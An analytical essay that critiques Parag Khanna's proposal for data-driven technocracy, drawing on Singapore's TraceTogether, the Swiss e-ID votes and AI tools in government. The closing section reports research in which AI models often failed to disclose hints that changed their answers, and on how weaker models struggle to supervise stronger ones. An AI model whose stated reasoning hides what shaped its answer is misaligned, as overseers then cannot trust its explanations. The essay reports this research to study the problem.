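Laniuk objects to the data collection itself. He defines surveillance as gathering intelligence about people in order to control them, and concludes that the info-state would be a "massive surveillance state". He cites page 86 of the book, where Khanna wants social media to become "a strategic tool for gathering knowledge about citizens' priorities". Laniuk compares this with Thomas More's *Utopia*, whose citizens have no taverns or "lurking corners" and live in full view of one another.

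Laniuk's charge is too broad. A traffic count or an anonymous survey doesn't control anyone, and governments have taken censuses for centuries. The charge is much stronger where officials can trace data to a named person and use it for a purpose that person never agreed to.

Khanna sees some of the danger. According to Fichter, Khanna accepts that tracking and controlling the internet can give governments an excuse to abuse their powers. Khanna adds that such conduct does nothing for their legitimacy, which grows only when they notice the concerns people raise online and act on them. But Fichter also reports that Khanna credits the Chinese authorities, who censor posts on Weibo and WeChat and punish users, with taking criticism of pollution and corruption seriously. Punishing users is cruel, and it is also a bad way to collect information, because frightened people stop writing what they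 think.

Acknowledging that governments can abuse data protects nobody unless someone can stop them. Each of Khanna's two model countries has since had a public dispute over this.

### Police access to TraceTogether

TraceTogether was Singapore's contact-tracing programme for COVID-19. An app or a small token recorded which other users a person had been near. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, said that the state would use the data only for contact tracing, and other ministers gave similar assurances.

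Desmond Tan, minister of state for home affairs, contradicted them on 4 January 2021. He told an MP that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data, of which the government was "the custodian" (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The police had used the data in a murder case, BloombergQuint reported in *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder*. On 5 January, Balakrishnan told Parliament that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance, according to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site.

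Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Government Office admitted the error on 8 January in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). It promised a law that would limit police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Two ministers consulted journalists, lawyers, technology experts and academics the same day, when the government was already announcing the law's main terms.

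Parliament passed the law in February under an urgent procedure. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) that the limits would override any other written law and that officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. An MP from the opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in the government had corrected the ministers' assurances in all those months.

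The episode partly supports Khanna's view of Singapore as a responsive technocracy. Criticism changed the law within weeks, and the government later shut the programme down and deleted the data. In *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the ministry named one exception, the records from a May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely. But the state held the data throughout, and citizens could only complain while the government and its parliamentary majority decided when the police could use it.

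Their complaints would not have shown up in the usage figures. BloombergQuint reported take-up of 78 per cent of the population when the news broke, and the ministry reported more than 80 per cent on 1 February. An analyst who inferred people's wishes from their behaviour might have concluded that nobody minded, although worry about the pandemic may also have influenced take-up.

Deleting the data also made it harder to measure whether the policy had worked, which Khanna's loop depends on. When an MP later asked how many cases TraceTogether had found that conventional tracing would have missed, Singapore's Ministry of Health replied that it no longer had detailed data. The government could have avoided some of this loss by keeping anonymous totals, since the 2021 law did not protect data that identified nobody.

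### The Swiss votes on electronic identity

Swiss citizens were able to block a digital identity law by referendum. Their parliament passed the law in 2019 to create an electronic identity, or e-ID, with which people could open a bank account or request an official document online. The Swiss government's *Federal Act on Electronic Identification Services (e-ID Act)* page explains that federally approved companies, cantons or communes would have issued the e-ID, while the federal government checked applicants' identities. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 7 March 2021 voters rejected the law by 1,778,196 to 984,574, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 7. März 2021* (2021).

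Voters objected mainly to private issuers, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID Act* page, so a second law made the federal government the issuer and kept the e-ID voluntary. *Switzerland's Trek Toward a National Digital Identity System* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes the intervening years of national debate over what kind of e-ID could meet citizens' demands for transparency, privacy and security.

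The lower house of the Swiss parliament approved the new e-ID law by 170 votes to 25 and the upper house by 43 to 1, according to the Swiss government's *Parliament adopts the e-ID Act* (2024). The last polls before the referendum also pointed to a clear yes, Swissinfo's *Swiss voters set to abolish rental tax* reports. But only 50.39 per cent of voters approved the law on 28 September 2025.

This result supports Khanna's complaint about representatives, since parliament was almost unanimous on a question that split voters nearly in half. But the polls were wrong too, and experts who relied on them would have been as surprised as the politicians. The referendum was also an imperfect measure of opinion. Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters' acceptance of e-ID* attributes the narrow margin to a property-tax question on the same ballot, which drew conservative rural voters to the polls.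 The Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025) reports turnout of 49.55 per cent, so only about a quarter of the electorate voted for the law.

Swisscom, the state-controlled telecoms firm, had also given 30,000 francs to a committee campaigning for the law. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused in April 2026 to consider complaints about the gift because opponents had filed them too late, according to its *Beschwerden verspätet* (2026), and the vote stood.

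Even so, the close result changed the system. A month after the vote, Swiss government officials asked in the slides *Nach der Abstimmung, was jetzt?* (2025) how such large discrepancies between "politics" and "people" could arise. The justice minister told officials to adopt the opponents' main criticisms as far as possible, although the opponents had lost. The government's *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026) sets out the changes. Organisations that check e-IDs must list in a public register what data they want and why, and the app will warn users about any that ask for too much. In June 2026 the government postponed the launch, planned for that December, without setting a new date. It wanted better protection against deepfakes and malware, according to its *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026).

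The Swiss e-ID also limits how much anyone can learn from its use. Each person will receive several technically different e-IDs and present each one only once, so that nobody can link the transactions. Linked records would be very useful to a government that wanted to infer its citizens' needs from their behaviour, but Switzerland, one of Khanna's two best info-states, has designed its e-ID to prevent them.

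## AI-assisted governance

*Technocracy in America* appeared in 2017, almost six years before the public release of ChatGPT. AI systems can now draft policy analysis, summarise thousands of public comments and, if a government allows it, choose who wins a contract. Khanna has said little in public about what this means for his proposal.

### Khanna on AI since the book

Most of his remarks concern business and geopolitics. In *India proves that AI domination will not be a US versus China*, an India Today interview after India's AI summit in early 2026, he recommended India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems through which Indians prove their identity and make payments. He thinks it will appeal to countries that distrust both American corporations and the Chinese state. An info-state could run its services on such systems, but Khanna was discussing who supplies the technology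 rather than how a government should make decisions with it.

He also sells AI-based forecasts to insurers, property companies, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. According to The Peak's *Why AlphaGeo CEO Dr Parag Khanna believes geography holds the key*, his company produces them by feeding tens of billions of data points on climate, property and population into a machine-learning system. For 2026 he planned to "code geopolitics" by putting numbers on tariffs, conflicts and alliances, and to simulate the migration of billions of people. His keynote *From Prediction to Policy* (2025) covered AI and climate risk, and his website lists an October 2026 talk at the London School of Economics on using AI for climate resilience. Because he sells such forecasts, he has a financial interest in governments and investors trusting this kind of forecast.

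Khanna has been less enthusiastic about language models. He told finews.asia in early 2025 that he did not use them, because AI "takes away authenticity". A year later, the host of Tank Talks Asia's *The World Is In Crisis, So... Where Should You Live?* suggested that it was a little dangerous not to know what happens inside the black box. "Of course it is dangerous," Khanna replied. He added that a model draws inferences about a person from data on the rest of humanity, and complained that chatbots keep returning to subjects the user has dropped. An info-state would also have to draw inferences about some people from data on others, since no survey reaches everyone.

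None of these remarks links AI to direct technocracy, so the connection comes from other writers. Khanna may make the connection himself in *Philosopher Kings*, a book on governance in a technological age that The Peak expected in 2026. It would be his eighth book, and his website still listed seven in late November.

In a direct technocracy, AI could be used to help the experts by analysing policy for officials, and to help with public consultation by gathering and summarising opinion. An AI system that made the decisions itself would replace the experts, which Khanna has not proposed.

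### Analysis for officials

AlphaGeo's work shows the appeal of using AI for analysis. Khanna told finews.asia that, after allowing for climate risk, the company put India's 2030 GDP $500 billion, or about 6 per cent, below the finance ministry's projection of $8.26 trillion. A finance minister would want to know about such a gap, but the ministry could not fully trace the reasons for it because the estimate depends on AlphaGeo's proprietary scores for each place.

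Khanna also told Tank Talks Asia that his company had warned about rising insurance costs in Cape Coral, Florida, while others were still rushing to buy homes there. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal called the city America's worst-performing housing market, which Khanna took as "great validation". One correct warning is weak evidence of accuracy unless we also know how many warnings were wrong. Khanna said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he cares only whether a forecast plays out, and a government could reasonably hold him to that by asking for his company's full forecasting record.

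Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, envision a much larger role for AI in government. They start from the argument of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer, that officials have limited attention and so settle for good-enough solutions. Bullock and his co-authors suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, could remove this limit. One system might carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks through a single interface. They also warn that a state with such a system could become despotic or lose its legitimacy to private groups that also have AGI.

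If proponents of AI-assisted governance are right about its benefits, Khanna's expert committees would become far more capable. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that AGI would not solve the main problem, because much of what bureaucrats do is choose between aims that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, which created public jobs during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A computer can find the best way to reach a stated goal, but someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

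Farrell and Shalizi also argue that statistical models do well on average by doing worse in rare cases. They add that junior officials would learn to manipulate an AI system's sources. Chinese provincial officials already falsify the growth figures by which Beijing judges them. If Beijing judged them by AI-written reports instead, they could have their staff write documents that would make the reports flattering.

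The objection about rare cases depends on how well the systems work, and they are improving fast, but the objection about conflicting aims would hold even for a perfect system. Such a system could predict how many asthma attacks a road charge would prevent, but not determine how much commuters should pay to prevent one. This second objection weakens Khanna's premise that experts with enough data can identify the best policy for society in the long run.

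The essay is more favorable to another of Khanna's premises, that experienced officials are valuable. Junior staff often know local circumstances that their superiors don't, and agencies do much of their coordinating by adjusting to one another without orders from above. AI could help officials, for instance by combining files from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, likewise calls bureaucracy a vital and neglected asset for states competing in AI.

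Some people around the second Trump administration drew the opposite conclusion. Farrell and Shalizi report that one of the two asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the posts anyway. They also quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that a manager would soon be able to say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents would answer "how high?" Career officials can delay or refuse an unlawful order. A president with fully obedient agents would not need those officials, so Khanna could no longer count on a strong civil service to restrain a bad president.

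Officials who rely on AI also rely on the companies that supply it. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), warn that AI agents could give a few firms unprecedented leverage over the state. Khanna sounded less worried at the Council on Foreign Relations that year, where he welcomed the federal government and the technology industry "agreeing to be on the same team". He argues for government by data partly because it bypasses special interests, but a committee that got its analysis from two or three companies would let those companies' interests influence its decisions.

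### Consulting citizens

AI has its longest practical record in consultation. The platform vTaiwan has used software to organise public debate for over a decade, including a dispute over Uber that set taxi drivers against passengers. Its best-known tool, Pol.is, lets people post short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that have support in every group. In a December 2023 article for the IMF, the political theorist Hélène Landemore described a newer version in which a language model represents each group, so that participants can question their opponents' position. Landemore put its reach at 12 million people, but this figure does not measure how many of them influenced a decision.

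Google DeepMind tested a more ambitious system in 2024, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning draft and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. The groups also only had to agree on a paragraph, which is easier than agreeing on a budget, and nobody had to carry out what they agreed.

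Officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used similar tools for actual planning in 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on Pol.is on about 4,000 ideas for the area's next 25 years, and language models from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the ideas into themes. More than half the ideas won at least 80 per cent support. This is encouraging for Khanna, since elections rarely reveal so much agreement. However, residents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not represent the whole area, and officials remained free to ignore the results.

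Summaries also lose information. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who finds language models good at sorting comments into broad themes and poor at spotting a new problem that only one person has noticed. Suppose a city received 10,000 comments on a road charge, with thousands complaining about the cost and one nurse writing that dialysis patients have to arrive at rush hour. A summary would include the complaints about cost and could easily omit the nurse's comment. If officials read a random hundred of the comments, they would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing hers. They could also ask the system for unusual comments, but it would have to distinguish valuable ones from merely strange ones.

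Other researchers have tried to predict what citizens want without asking them about each policy. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's remaining choices more accurately than assuming that each person backs the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics. In a 2024 experiment, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

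Officials could use such predictions to decide which questions to put to the public, but even accurate predictions cannot replace a vote, because officials may ignore a prediction but must follow the result of a binding vote. Voters can also change their minds during a campaign, as many Swiss apparently did before the close e-ID vote of 2025.

A model that predicts most people's votes correctly can still get the result wrong. Suppose 52,000 people in a city support a measure and 48,000 oppose it. A model mistakes 6,000 supporters for opponents, perhaps because they resemble opponents in age and income, and mistakes 2,000 opponents for supporters. It is right about 92 per cent of the people, but it predicts only 48,000 votes in favour (52,000 − 6,000 + 2,000), and the measure fails. The 6,000 misclassified supporters could have corrected the error by voting.

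### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would choose the winners of public contracts. He wanted to reduce corruption, a long-standing problem in Albanian procurement. Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website for online services. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, and a video speech by Diella was played in parliament later in September.

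Public contracts look like a good place to try automated decisions, because people broadly agree that the best bid should win and that nobody should pay a bribe. But corruption can start before any bids arrive. An official who wants to favour a company can write the requirements so that only that company meets them, and it will then win even if the bids are compared fairly. Rama's announcement did not show whether Diella helps. To find out, Albanians would need to see how often a tender attracts only one bidder, what the state pays compared with market prices, and how many losing companies win on appeal.

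That November, The New York Times (2025) published *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, an essay by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota. They open with Diella, which they call the first real step towards "algocracy", or government by algorithm, and put the contracts at over $1 billion a year. They argue that algorithms can make government more efficient but cannot decide between competing values. If an algorithm sets a budget or refuses a benefit without explanation or appeal, citizens feel as powerless as they did before and have nobody to hold accountable.

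A government could partly answer the criticism by adding explanations and a right of appeal. The objection about values is stronger, because whoever told Diella how to weigh local jobs against a low price would be making the political decision.

Schmidt and Sorota support Khanna's premise that people want better results and more say than elections now give them. They cite surveys in 12 rich countries where most adults are dissatisfied with how their democracy works, and they want AI to summarise public comments, explain trade-offs and put laws into plain language. But they challenge his premise that good results can make up for a lack of participation, because they think an efficient system that people cannot question would deepen distrust.

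In three rounds of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project in 2025, people thought AI chatbots could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Khanna might welcome that finding, but like his figure of 49 per cent for expert rule, it does not show that people would agree to give up voting.

### Repression and accountability

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) examine how governments use AI. It lets security services search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than staff could. As the cost of running advanced models falls, poorer states can afford to do the same. Feldstein and Joshi report that the world's average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in democracies such as the United States and Italy as well as in China and Russia.

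The number of countries above the average rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, but this means less because the average itself moved. The scores also don't separate the effect of AI from that of governments becoming more repressive for other reasons. The falling cost of surveillance is the more worrying part of the argument, since it would help any government that wanted to spy on its citizens.

Feldstein and Joshi find hope in the same technologies. In Hungary, new channels of communication and the exposure of corruption helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised through phones and social media and forced their leaders out. Phones played a larger role than AI in these cases. The examples support Khanna's premise that online activity can reveal what angers people, but weaken his premise that governments will act on this information, because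 voters or protesters removed these leaders.

Censorship deprives a ruler of information, and that lack of information also limits what AI can do. Farrell and Shalizi cite Yang (2026), who argues that an AI system would have to learn to predict unrest from open dissent, which authoritarian states suppress.

### Whether experts can check the advice

Khanna's experts are supposed to lead because they know more than the public, which has to trust their judgment. If an AI system knows more than the experts, they have to trust it in the same way. Ramos, in a 2024 essay for Wisdom of Crowds, worried that "trust the experts" would become "trust the machine". People trust science because others can repeat the experiments, but it is very hard to reconstruct how an AI system reaches an answer.

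People can check some AI advice without knowing how the system produced it. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, and a city can compare a traffic forecast with next month's traffic. Advice is hardest to check when it rests on judgment and its outcome is years away.

Experts sometimes miss errors that a simple check would catch. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a A$440,000 report on welfare compliance after an academic found that it cited nonexistent works and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged using a language model. Anyone could have looked up the references, but neither the firm nor the department caught the errors before publication.

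Asking the system for its reasons does not necessarily help. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, but an official should not assume that a model's written explanation shows how it reached its answer. Farrell and Shalizi add that models may give no sign when a case is unlike anything in their training, and they cite 2026 work by Hägele and colleagues in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned.

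Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used games to test how well a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage would be expected to score about 91 per cent. At that gap, the weaker model succeeded 52 per cent of the time when it judged a debate, but only about 10 per cent of the time when it had to find a flaw hidden in computer code. A ministry's work differs from these games, and human experts have knowledge that a weak model lacks, but the results suggest that a committee would do better to commission opposing analyses from separate systems and judge between them than to search one long report for mistakes.

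Khanna wants experts above all for long-term choices, which are the hardest to check. A city sees the effect of a road charge within weeks and can reverse the policy, but a pension reform may take thirty years to succeed or fail. If an AI system recommended a reform that the committee's own economists thought unwise, the committee could not wait to see whether the reform worked before deciding. It would have to either accept advice it could not fully check or overrule a system that had often been right.
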